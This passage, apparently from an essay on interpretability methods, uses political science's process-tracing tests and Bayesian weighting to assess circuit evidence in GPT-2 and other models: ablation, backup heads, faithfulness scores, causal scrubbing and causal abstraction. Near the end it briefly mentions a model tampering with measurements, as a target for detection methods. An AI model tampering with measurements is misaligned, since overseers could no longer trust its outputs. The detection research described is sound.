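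Every test also relies on a generalization from outside the case. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that peasants in eastern Prussia lacked strong village communities because they had very little land and landlords supervised them closely. This assumes that strong peasant communities require some land and some autonomy. If the assumption is false, the observation about Prussia doesn't rule out strong communities there. If it is true only most of the time, the hoop test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test. Mahoney therefore prefers generalizations that are almost too obvious to state. He also holds that passing several hard hoop tests can come close to passing a smoking-gun test.

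### Classifying circuit evidence

Political scientists often apply the tests to research that never mentions them. Collier's *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) notes that most studies that methodologists cite as models of process tracing do not use the tests explicitly. Circuit papers do not use them either, so the classification below is new, and others might reasonably classify some entries differently.

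| Evidence | Usual strength | What would make it a good hoop test | What would make it a smoking gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Easy hoop | The claim specifies which position the head reads from, and few other heads attend there | Nothing, because attention does not show what the head writes |
| Top activating examples | Straw in the wind | The analyst specifies in advance which other texts should and should not activate the component | Nothing, because the examples do not show what the component causes |
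| Ablation effect | Straw in the wind | The analyst prevents other components from compensating | The damage takes a specific form that no other explanation predicts |
| Patching effect | Anything from a straw to a smoking gun | The same precaution as for ablation | The output changes to a specific answer that no other explanation predicts |
| Faithfulness score | Easy hoop | The analyst fixes the method and pass mark in advance, and plausible rival circuits fail | Every plausible rival circuit fails, which is rarely possible to show |
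| Prediction on new inputs | Strong for the algorithm, weak for the circuit | The explanation implies a definite result | The result would be very surprising under any other explanation |

If three name movers in GPT-2 small copy the correct name to the output, they must attend to the indirect object. This is a hoop test, and the heads pass it: Wang and colleagues found that they place an average of 0.59 of their attention there. Few political scientists ever have a rule as reliable as the one behind this test. Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions, so a head that ignored the indirect object's position could not be copying the name from there.

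But this hoop test is easy to pass. The two negative name movers also attend to the name, yet they push its score down. Attention shows where a head reads from but not what it does with the information. The copying score is a much harder test. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. By Mahoney's standard this is strong evidence, because so few heads would pass. It comes close to a smoking gun for the narrow claim that these heads can copy names. Testing the wider claim, that this copying determines the model's answer, requires an intervention.

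Wang and colleagues did not enforce one of the study's hoop tests. Duplicate token heads should attend to earlier copies of the current token, even in random text. One of the three heads did not, but they kept it in the group and called it "fuzzy". This may have been reasonable, since a head could behave differently on gibberish. But if failing the test would not have eliminated a head, the test was only a straw in the wind, even for the two heads that passed. This is a good reason to follow Ricks and Liu's advice and write down the consequences of failure before running a test.

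Analysts usually name features in attribution graphs from their top activating examples, the texts that activate a feature most strongly. If a feature's top examples all mention Texas, it might represent Texas, the American South, or places with a lot of oil. The top examples also reveal little about moderate activations, where the feature may respond to something else. To turn the label into a hoop test, an analyst could list texts that should activate a Texas feature, such as a passage about Houston that never names the state, and texts that should not, such as passages about Louisiana. The experiment on random tokens was a test of this kind, and it showed that the label "name mover" was too narrow.

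### Ablation and the backup heads

Ablation is a hoop test if removing a component should damage the job it does. The claim that the three name mover heads supply the answer fails this test, because the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues ablated all three. A strict process tracer would have to eliminate that claim.

That would be a mistake, because the generalization is false. When the name movers were removed, other heads took over their work. A hospital's standby generator keeps the lights on during a power cut, but that doesn't mean it was running beforehand. The ablation rules out the claim that the model needs the name movers, but not the claim that they normally do that work.

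Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the takeover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their version of the experiment, removing the name movers reduced the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution to the answer, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

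To find out how much the backups were hiding, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups, which means they held the backups' outputs at the values from the intact model. The backups could then do what they normally do but could not compensate. This is a much fairer hoop test:

| Condition | Preference for the correct name | Fall from the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.57 | – |
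| Name movers removed | 2.29 | 0.28 |
| Name movers removed, known backups frozen | 1.72 | 0.85 |
| Name movers removed, eight heads chosen by the new method frozen | 1.39 | 1.18 |

The last two rows follow from the reported losses of 0.57 and 0.90. Freezing eight random heads caused a loss of 0.27 with an uncertainty of 0.37, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. So plain ablation understated the name movers' importance by a factor of at least three. More than half of the preference remains in the last row. Either other components were compensating, or the name movers contribute less to the answer than the original account suggests.

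Copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a word that earlier components have promoted, may explain the further compensation. The negative name movers fit this description. Once the name movers are removed, such heads have less to suppress, so the correct name recovers some of its score without any head taking over the name movers' function. Rushing and Nanda (2024) note in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that earlier research explained part of the backup behaviour this way.

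The backups also create the opposite problem, because an analyst who ablates a single backup may conclude that it does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component. They construct a model in which the two have the same activations, the same influence on small changes in the output, and no effect when ablated alone, so any score based only on these measurements ranks them equally. The proof shows that such a case is possible, but not how often it occurs. GPT-2's backups are not completely dormant, since they contribute 0.57 in the intact model.

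Their solution is to measure each head's ablation effect twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and to look for growth:

growth = effect of ablating the head after the name movers are gone − effect of ablating it in the intact model

Removing an irrelevant head has no effect either time, while removing a backup has little effect the first time and a large one the second. If you pick one of the eight known backups and one other head at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. The increase in effect also depends on which heads are missing. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss did about as much damage, the figure dropped to 40%, slightly worse than guessing.

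An analyst has to know about the primary heads before using this method, and the evidence outside the indirect-object task is weaker. Growth agreed with a separate measure of compensation in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### How common is self-repair?

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation that backup heads provide in GPT-2 in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters. When they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, a later attention layer increased its contribution. Analysts therefore can't assume that ablation works as a hoop test in models other than GPT-2. Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so might reward redundancy. Dropout may still contribute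 in GPT-2, but it isn't necessary for compensation, because the larger model was trained without it.

McGrath and colleagues also compared two measures of a layer's importance: how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred word, and how much that score falls when they ablate the layer. For most prompts and layers, the second was smaller than the first. It should have been at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

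Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair across ordinary training text and in several families of models. They define it as the difference between the change in the score and the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, then:

self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

When many of the heads in later layers were ablated, the rest of the model compensated for the loss. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. This variation rules out a simple correction, such as doubling every ablation effect.

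Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before computing its final scores, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair. It occurs even when the removed head is in the last layer, where no later head can replace it. An analyst who wants a fair hoop test should therefore hold both the rescaling and the backups constant. The backups in the indirect-object task are not a product of rescaling, however. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling constant, their method became better at identifying these backups, improving from 94% to 98%.

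Path patching avoids much of the problem because it keeps the other heads' outputs at their original values while changing one head's direct contribution. The name movers clearly passed this test. It was probably the best hoop test in the original study, although it covers only direct effects.

A large ablation effect is not conclusive either, because removing a component can hurt task performance by damaging something general, such as the model's handling of grammar. Gong and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much each removal changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. A removal that hurts the task but changes little else is better evidence, though another explanation could still predict the same result.

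### When patching is a smoking gun

Replacing a component's activations with those from an unrelated prompt is a form of ablation and has the same weakness. Patching is more powerful when the analyst inserts specific information and predicts a specific change.

The test of the position signal is a good example. Duplicate token heads and induction heads might pass on either the repeated name or the position where it first appeared. If they pass on the position, changing the position should matter and changing the name should not, and if they pass on the name, the reverse should hold. Changing the position mattered a great deal, while changing the name hardly mattered.

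This is the closest the study comes to a doubly decisive test, because it supports one answer and nearly eliminates the other, at least for the information these particular heads provide. The S-inhibition heads still make some use of the name's identity, which presumably reaches them by another route. They attend to the second mention of the subject, where they could read the name directly.

Similarly, in experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, swapping in California features made the model answer "Sacramento". This is close to smoking-gun evidence that Haiku *can* use the state as an intermediate step. It is weaker evidence about how much Haiku relied on that step in the original prompt, because the swap might make a minor route dominant.

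### Why a high faithfulness score is often an easy hoop

If a circuit carries out a behaviour, it should reproduce that behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled. Faithfulness measures this, so it is a natural hoop test, and the indirect-object circuit seems to pass comfortably with a score of 87%. The strength of this evidence depends on which other circuits would also have passed.

The whole network would get 100%, so any circuit can pass if it is large enough. The researchers also made the test easier by leaving the MLPs intact and replacing the other heads with averages that preserve whatever the sentences have in common. The circuit therefore did not have to compute that a name should come next. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that replacing activations with zeros would remove this information too, so the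 circuit would have to include the mechanism that supplies it. They conclude that the task "cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

The faithfulness score also doesn't depend on the roles the analyst assigns to the heads. If someone swapped the labels "name mover" and "duplicate token head", the same 26 heads would still score 87%. Faithfulness can support a claim about which heads belong to the circuit, but a claim about what each head does needs other evidence.

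Analysts often choose a circuit because it is faithful, and many automated methods search directly for a high faithfulness score, so a circuit found this way was always likely to pass a faithfulness test. Mahoney sees nothing wrong with devising a test after looking at a case, provided the researcher then applies it to different evidence. Testing the circuit on new prompts helps, but prompts from the same templates are not very different.

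Some comparisons do make the test harder. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. It reports that every circuit beat all of its random competitors, so a good score is not trivial. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) also uses random circuits, and it lets the analyst adjust the difficulty by choosing which kinds to include. This is close to a statistical version of Mahoney's harder hoop.

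A proposed circuit's serious competitors are not random circuits but others that an analyst might have published, and these often pass faithfulness tests too. The cruder 13-head circuit was more faithful than the one Wang and colleagues preferred. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies networks small enough that every candidate explanation can be listed, and finds that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit can have several interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that, in real models, alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. A faithfulness score may therefore be stronger evidence for a circuit when the model is confident.

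The analyst's choice of method also affects how hard the hoop test is to pass. Miller and colleagues recalculated the indirect-object circuit's score with other reasonable methods. Ablating connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the logit difference in favor of the right name was larger in the circuit than in the full model. Some other combinations of methods gave scores below 0%. Averaging the logit differences and then taking a percentage gave a lower score than computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging those.

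The average also doesn't show how much scores differ between prompts. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can still have a good average while matching the model on few of them. An analyst could make the hoop test stricter by requiring a minimum score on most individual prompts.

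Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness at least picks the better of two circuits of equal size. On most tasks, they judged the circuits by how often each gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. Among circuits from four automated search methods, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. They also compared the published indirect-object circuit with altered versions of it. When they disabled the rest of the network by replacing its activations with averages, faithfulness scores ranked the pair wrongly 33.9% of the time. The error rate was 4.4% when they used activations from other prompts instead.

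Their standard for the better circuit was also applied with the rest of the network disabled, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements between two imperfect scores. But many of the gaps were large. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, they scored circuits by correct answers instead of agreement with the model. When they used zeros, faithfulness was higher for the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs that circuit was correct about 26 percentage points less often. Because faithfulness can be higher for a circuit that is this much worse, it is a poor way to eliminate rivals.

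A hoop test can be too strict. Shi and colleagues also propose three strict tests: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt, removing the circuit should leave nothing that tracks the model's performance, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that researchers had programmed into a model by hand passed all three tests, but the indirect-object circuit passed none.

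This result rules out a claim that Wang and colleagues never made, that the 26 heads are the complete and exact mechanism. A circuit that recovered 87% of the logit difference on every prompt would fail the first test, because the full model would always do better. To use faithfulness as a hoop test, an analyst has to state how approximate the claim is and choose a pass mark to match.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

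Wang and colleagues predicted that GPT-2 would make more errors when they repeated both names, and its error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Such errors are normally very rare, so by Mahoney's standard this was a hard hoop test for the claim that the model relies on repetition. It is only a straw-in-the-wind test for the claim about 26 particular heads.

The experiment is also a hoop test for the three-step procedure that the circuit supposedly carries out. The procedure discards every name that appears twice and outputs the one that is left. When both names are repeated, none is left, so the model should choose the wrong name about half the time. It still gave the correct name the higher logit in more than three quarters of cases, with an average logit difference of 1.23. Taken literally, the procedure fails the test, and the model must have some other way of telling the names apart, perhaps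 from their order or from which one is the subject of the last clause.

A prediction about particular heads would test the circuit more directly. Wang and colleagues noticed that in these sentences the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second mention of the indirect object. If this attention causes the errors, replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs from a sentence without the extra mention should remove most of them, while doing the same to other heads in the same layers should not.

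## Does the power to intervene make process tracing unnecessary?

Political scientists developed process tracing partly because they can rarely experiment on the events they study. They can't rerun the Korean War with an American government that has no moral objection to nuclear weapons. A circuit analyst, however, can copy GPT-2, alter one attention head, and run both versions on the same 100,000 sentences. One objection to comparing the two methods is therefore that people who can run experiments don't need rules for arguing from single cases, if those rules are a substitute for experiments.

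Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine scientists who could record a brain's activity at any level of detail and alter it with unlimited precision. Researchers who study neural networks are often in this position already, limited mainly by the cost of computing. But Geiger and colleagues cite a long line of authors who argue that such access would still leave us far from understanding human thought. A complete record of how a brain responds to every manipulation would be an enormous list of effects, and someone would still have to find a simpler description that accounts for them.

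### Counterfactual evidence

Work in the philosophy of causation supports the objection. James Woodward explains causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) in terms of what would change under an intervention. Millière and Buckner apply this account to language models in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. In their version, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else in the system stays fixed.

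Millière and Buckner use this definition to explain why finding information inside a network is not enough. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property of the input from a model's activations. If you threw block letters into a pond, you might work out the word from the ripples with good enough instruments, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. In the same way, a probe can find a property that the model never uses.

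Rosa Runhardt, a philosopher of social science, applies Woodward's account to process tracing in *Evidence for Causal Mechanisms in Social Science* (2015). Runhardt objects that process tracers do not commit to an account of causation, so they may be unable to distinguish causal links from correlations. If Woodward is right, each link is a separate causal claim that needs evidence about what would have happened to the later step if something had changed the earlier one.

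This standard is hard for a historian to meet. Tannenwald found officials who raised moral objections to nuclear weapons, and the United States did not use the weapons. But an official who had already decided on military grounds might have mentioned morality as an extra reason. To support the claim that the objections affected the decision, a historian could look for an official who changed position when the objection came up, or for a similar decision in which nobody raised it. Such evidence is hard to find, and the comparison never holds everything else fixed.

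By this standard, circuit analysts are much better placed than political scientists. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads and watched the name movers' attention shift towards the subject. They then altered the heads that feed into the S-inhibition heads. Each experiment tested one link while they controlled the rest of the computation. Even if every link passes its test, the effect may not travel along the whole chain. An early head might change one signal in a middle head while the last head responds only to a different signal from that head. Analysts can usually check for this by altering the first step and measuring the last.

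### What a patching result assumes

An experiment shows what happened when someone intervened. To infer how the model normally works, an analyst also needs the identification assumptions that Lin and Liu want authors to disclose. Economists often state theirs. In a study of a job-training scheme, for example, they might assume that people who enrolled were otherwise comparable to those who did not, after accounting for recorded differences such as age and education. They might also assume that one person's training does not affect another's wages.

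Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching: that the components under study account for all the causal routes to the behaviour, that the patch does not activate a parallel route that is normally dormant, and that the metric reflects the property the analyst wants to explain.

The first assumption failed for the indirect-object circuit, according to the paper that introduced it, and further experiments can test it in other circuits. The second is harder to test because the intervention itself creates the problem, as in at least one well-known patching illusion. An analyst can check whether a route is active in the unaltered model, but a large network has too many possible routes to check them all. The third assumption is partly a decision about what to explain. GPT-2 can rank the right name above the wrong one and still rank some other word above both. Explaining why it ranks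 one name above the other therefore doesn't by itself explain its answer, and another patching experiment can't change that.

Larger samples do not help with any of these assumptions, a point Lin and Liu summarise as "Validation is not identification." Suppose a patch restores 75% of a model's preference for "Paris" on 50 prompts. Repeating the experiment on 50,000 prompts might narrow the estimate to between 74.8% and 75.2%. But if the patch works by activating a dormant route, the more precise estimate still measures something the model doesn't normally do.

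### Causal scrubbing

Several formal tests go beyond patching one component at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022, uses the fact that a precise explanation implies many changes that should make no difference. The analyst draws the explanation as a small diagram and says which part of the network corresponds to each step. An algorithm then replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this is harmless. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains.

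Redwood Research illustrates the method with a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D checks whether either condition holds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and component C are irrelevant. In the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both first numbers are greater than 3, so the algorithm can replace A's activation on one input with its activation on the other. It cannot do this with B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as it can in a single run.

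One test used a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The table shows how much of the model's performance remained as the researchers made their hypothesis more specific. A score of 0% means the loss was the same as with randomly shuffled labels.

| Hypothesis | Performance preserved |
|---|---|
| Three heads pass the important information to the output, each performing a stated check | 93% |
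| The same, plus an account of how the first two heads get their information | 88% |
| The same, plus an account of how the third head gets its information | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

The first hypothesis is not necessarily the best explanation just because it has the highest score. The hypothesis that every detail of the network matters permits no replacements, so it preserves 100% of the performance but explains nothing. As with hoop tests, the scores are informative only if we also judge how strong a claim each hypothesis is.

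Causal scrubbing was most useful when it contradicted a popular account. Induction heads supposedly look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. In a two-layer model, a simple version of this account preserved only 35% of the performance on text where induction is likely to help. The researchers then revised the hypothesis to let information flow along more routes, for example by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and the revised version preserved 86%. But they made these revisions in response to earlier scores on the same kind of text, so the 86% is weaker evidence than the same score would be for a hypothesis fixed in advance.

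Redwood Research describes two ways a wrong explanation can pass scrubbing. First, if two features always occur together in the data, explanations based on either one permit the same replacements and get the same score. Second, the analyst may overlook components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers. Scrubbing can remove the harm they do, which makes an incomplete explanation look complete.

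In a later review, one of the method's developers wrote that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that it gave mediocre results on the indirect-object task. The same researcher suggested that few others adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that it had often worked on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

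### Testing a whole circuit

Causal scrubbing produces a score but has no threshold for a good enough one. Shi and colleagues set explicit thresholds for their three strict tests. A circuit fails the first test if they can show that it outscores the full model on less than 40% or more than 60% of prompts. It fails the second if, once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's scores still depend on the full model's scores, which suggests that the circuit left out something relevant.

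The third test looks for unnecessary connections, so it needs a measure of how much removing a useless connection affects performance. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one connection from that path, and measure the change in performance. They repeat this 10,000 times for the indirect-object circuit. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if they can show that the effect of removing it falls below the top 10% of these changes.

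A GPT-2 circuit for choosing a later year failed all three tests, as the indirect-object circuit did. Two circuits from much smaller transformers did better. An induction circuit passed the second and third tests, and a circuit that completes code documentation passed only the third. About 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. Yet both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they clearly captured part of how the model does these tasks.

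Passing is harder to interpret than failing. A circuit passes the first two tests when the researchers do not find a significant difference or dependence, which is more likely with a small sample. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests miss a real defect. A process tracer would call these hoop tests, but they become harder to pass as the sample grows. An analyst should therefore report how large a defect the test could have detected.

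Shi and colleagues also measured the damage from removing each circuit. In all four transformer circuits, it was greater than the damage from removing the same number of random connections from elsewhere in the model. But in both GPT-2 tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing all of the model's connections. This happened when they replaced the missing activations with activations from altered prompts, but not when they used zeros. A circuit cannot be more necessary than the network that contains it, so even if the measurement is accurate, more damage can't mean here that more of the mechanism was removed.

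### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests the more ambitious claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. The network and the algorithm must give the same results when a researcher makes corresponding changes inside both. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes the approach as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

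In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the example is an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It has two intermediate variables and one output:

B₁ = 1 if the first two inputs match, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if the last two inputs match, otherwise 0

output = 1 if B₁ and B₂ match, otherwise 0

On the input 0, 0, 0, 0, both intermediate variables are 1, so the output is 1. On 0, 0, 0, 1, B₂ is 0. If a researcher runs the algorithm on the first input but gives B₂ its value from the second, the output should change to 0. A network that implements the algorithm should do the same when the researcher copies the part of its activations that represents B₂ from the second run into the first. This is activation patching with a precise prediction of the output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

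The difficulty is deciding which part of the activations represents B₂. It is rarely a single neuron, so researchers usually train a function, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into a new set of variables. They train it to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. This gives them a lot of freedom, and a second algorithm shows why that matters:

D₁ = 1 if the first two inputs match, otherwise 0

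D₂ = the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs

output = D₂

Here D₁ has no effect on the output. But suppose a researcher defines a new variable that equals 1 when D₁ and D₂ match. This variable always has the same value as B₂, and Geiger and colleagues show that the redescribed system is identical to the first algorithm. D₁ now appears to help produce the output, because changing it while keeping the new variable fixed requires changing D₂ too, and D₂ does affect the output.

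Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the test allows any alignment map, every network matches every algorithm that solves the same task, under fairly weak assumptions. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute what the algorithm would output and select activations that produce that output, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

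They also trained complicated maps on the indirect-object task, using a family of open models called Pythia. Accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. One Pythia model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complicated map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. These experiments go beyond the proof, which assumes that the network can solve the task. They are also a very effective test of a rival explanation, because if an untrained network gets a perfect score, the same score for a trained network cannot show that training produced the algorithm.

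Testing the map on new inputs helps only if they differ enough from the training data. In the main experiments, the maps also worked on prompts outside their training data, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names and tested on an entirely different set. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that considering generalization and prediction is the best way to approach disputes about which maps are permissible.

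Another defence is to allow only simple maps. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps followed the models' real abilities much more closely than complicated ones. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) finds that even linear maps can make a network appear to use an algorithm that it does not use. Its opening example is the false rule that a woman takes a plural verb, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Suppose one direction in a model's activations distinguishes men from women, and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into one variable. Copying that variable from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man then makes the verb plural, as the false rule predicts.

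This was a thought experiment, but the researchers found similar false features in real models on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Their maps were slightly more flexible than the rotations researchers often use. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for an accurate explanation but not sufficient. Process tracing calls this a hoop test. Anyone who knows English would reject the rule about women and plural verbs despite its high score, but analysts may have no such background knowledge when the algorithm is unfamiliar.

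### Checking results repeatedly and testing many candidates

The reliability of an experimental result also depends on how the analyst arrived at it. An analyst who checks the score after every hundred prompts and stops when it looks good will overestimate it, and so will one who tests many components and reports the best. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) presents a statistical method that accounts for both.

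The analyst first states which inputs and interventions the average is supposed to cover. If the number of trials is fixed in advance and every score lies between 0 and 1, a standard formula gives the number required:

trials = ln(2 / error probability) / (2 × margin²)

For a margin of 0.05 and an error probability of 5%, the formula gives 738 trials. It no longer applies if the analyst keeps checking the results and stops when satisfied. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, ranges that remain valid however often the analyst checks.

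The more efficient version tests each possible value of the true average by imagining a gambler who bets against it at fair odds. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. The analyst can therefore rule out any value against which the gambler would have reached 20 times the stake, and can stop at any time. In Asiaee's experiments, this usually took 10 to 30 times fewer trials than a simpler method that also allows repeated checking.

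GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them mattered, testing each with a 5% error rate would still pick out about seven by chance. The simplest correction divides the error rate by the number of candidates, in this case 5% by 144, which keeps the chance of even one false result below 5%. An analyst can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to cause failures, because the method reweights the results to recover the average originally specified.

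Asiaee applied the method to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect-object task. Copying the 13 heads' activations from a clean run into a corrupted one restored an estimated 97.2% of the preference for the right name, and 102 trials were enough to certify at least 90%. The three name movers alone restored 96.4%, and 110 trials were enough to certify the same minimum. Both results are strong, but they barely distinguish the two circuits. The name movers come late in the network, so their clean activations already contain the results of whatever the earlier heads did. An analyst with a completely wrong theory of those earlier heads could obtain the same certificate for the name movers.

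The certificate also depends on which interventions the analyst chooses. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits by swapping some of its internal values between images. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. At a 50% chance, its agreement fell to 68.9%, and none of the simplified versions could be certified at 90%. Asiaee states that the method solves estimation but leaves identification open.

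### Would better experiments be enough?

Process tracing governs which explanations an analyst compares and how the effects measured in experiments bear on each one. Adding place names to the prompts is an easy way to check whether a "name mover" also copies other proper nouns, but an analyst will do this only after thinking of that possibility. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges a similar limit of causal abstraction. Its researchers first had to work out which hypotheses to test, and they might miss the actual structure if they chose the wrong ones.

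The power to intervene is a reason to take rival explanations more seriously. A circuit analyst can often test a rival explanation the same day, while a historian may have no document that could test it, so the analyst has less excuse for leaving it out. For example, once researchers asked whether the alignment map could be producing the match by itself, they could find out directly by experimenting on random networks.

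One can reasonably argue that circuit analysis needs only better experimental methods. Redwood Research hoped to replace researchers' judgment with automatic checks, much as programmers test whether software has the properties it should. On this view, a precisely stated hypothesis determines the right experiment, and statistical methods can handle the uncertainty. More varied prompts can separate correlated features, and tests on untrained networks can reveal an overly flexible map. To catch omissions, Redwood Research proposes an adversary who may make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. None of these solutions came from political science. An experiment can decide between two explanations that predict different results, and calling the result a smoking gun adds nothing.

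A review of causal scrubbing argues, more radically, that faithful explanations of realistic models are probably out of reach, so researchers should judge their methods by practical results, such as whether a method can detect a model tampering with measurements. Someone who only wants a working detector may not need process tracing. But a researcher who also wants to explain why the detector works, or predict when it will fail, must again choose between explanations.

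The case for better experiments is strongest when researchers have already identified the competing explanations, and weaker when they still have to find them. Redwood Research's adversary refines an existing hypothesis and may never reach one that starts from a different idea. Researchers had been using alignment maps for some time before *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* showed that complicated ones could match untrained language models to the indirect-object algorithm. Process tracers try to reduce such delays by listing rival explanations, and what each one predicts, before they collect the evidence. This would take a circuit analyst very little work, but nobody has yet tested whether it would reveal the important rivals sooner.

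## How much should each piece of evidence count?

Process tracing's four tests classify one piece of evidence at a time, but an analyst with ten results, some weak and a few unfavourable, also needs a way to assess them together. Bayesian process tracing assigns each result a number and combines the numbers using a standard mathematical rule. Political scientists disagree about where the numbers should come from, and about whether a researcher who has to make them up is better off than one who argues in words.

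### Odds, ratios and decibels

The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable one explanation seemed than its rival before the evidence came in. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if that explanation is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which take the evidence into account.

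Suppose, as an invented example, that 3 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small copy names. An analyst picks a head at random and gives it a test that 90% of name-copying heads and 10% of the others pass. The prior odds are 3 to 141 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so if the head passes, the posterior odds are 27 to 141, a probability of 16%. The head still probably doesn't copy names, because about 14 of the heads that don't copy names would pass too. If earlier experiments had already raised the probability to 50%, the same result would raise it to 90%.

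Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend converting the likelihood ratio into decibels, the unit of loudness:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A likelihood ratio of 2 is worth about 3 decibels, a ratio of 5 about 7, and a ratio of 1,000 exactly 30. Evidence that is equally probable under both explanations is worth 0, and evidence for the rival has a negative weight. Analysts can keep a running total by adding decibels instead of multiplying ratios. People perceive loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale, and Fairfield and Charman hope the analogy with sound will make researchers' judgments more consistent. The smallest noticeable change in loudness is about 3 decibels. Fairfield and Charman suggest about 30 for decisive evidence, which is the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation.

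Each of the four tests then becomes a pair of probabilities. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the weights follow from them.

| Test | Chance of passing if the explanation is true | Chance of passing if the rival is true | Weight of a pass | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | +2 dB | −2 dB |
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | +3 dB | −17 dB |
| Smoking gun | 50% | 1% | +17 dB | −3 dB |
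| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | +20 dB | −20 dB |

A failed hoop test counts for so much because a true explanation would fail it only 1% of the time, while the rival would fail it 50% of the time. Failure is therefore smoking-gun evidence for the rival. The same arithmetic supports Mahoney's point that passing a harder hoop test counts for more. If the rival would pass only 5% of the time instead of 50%, a pass counts for 13 decibels instead of 3.

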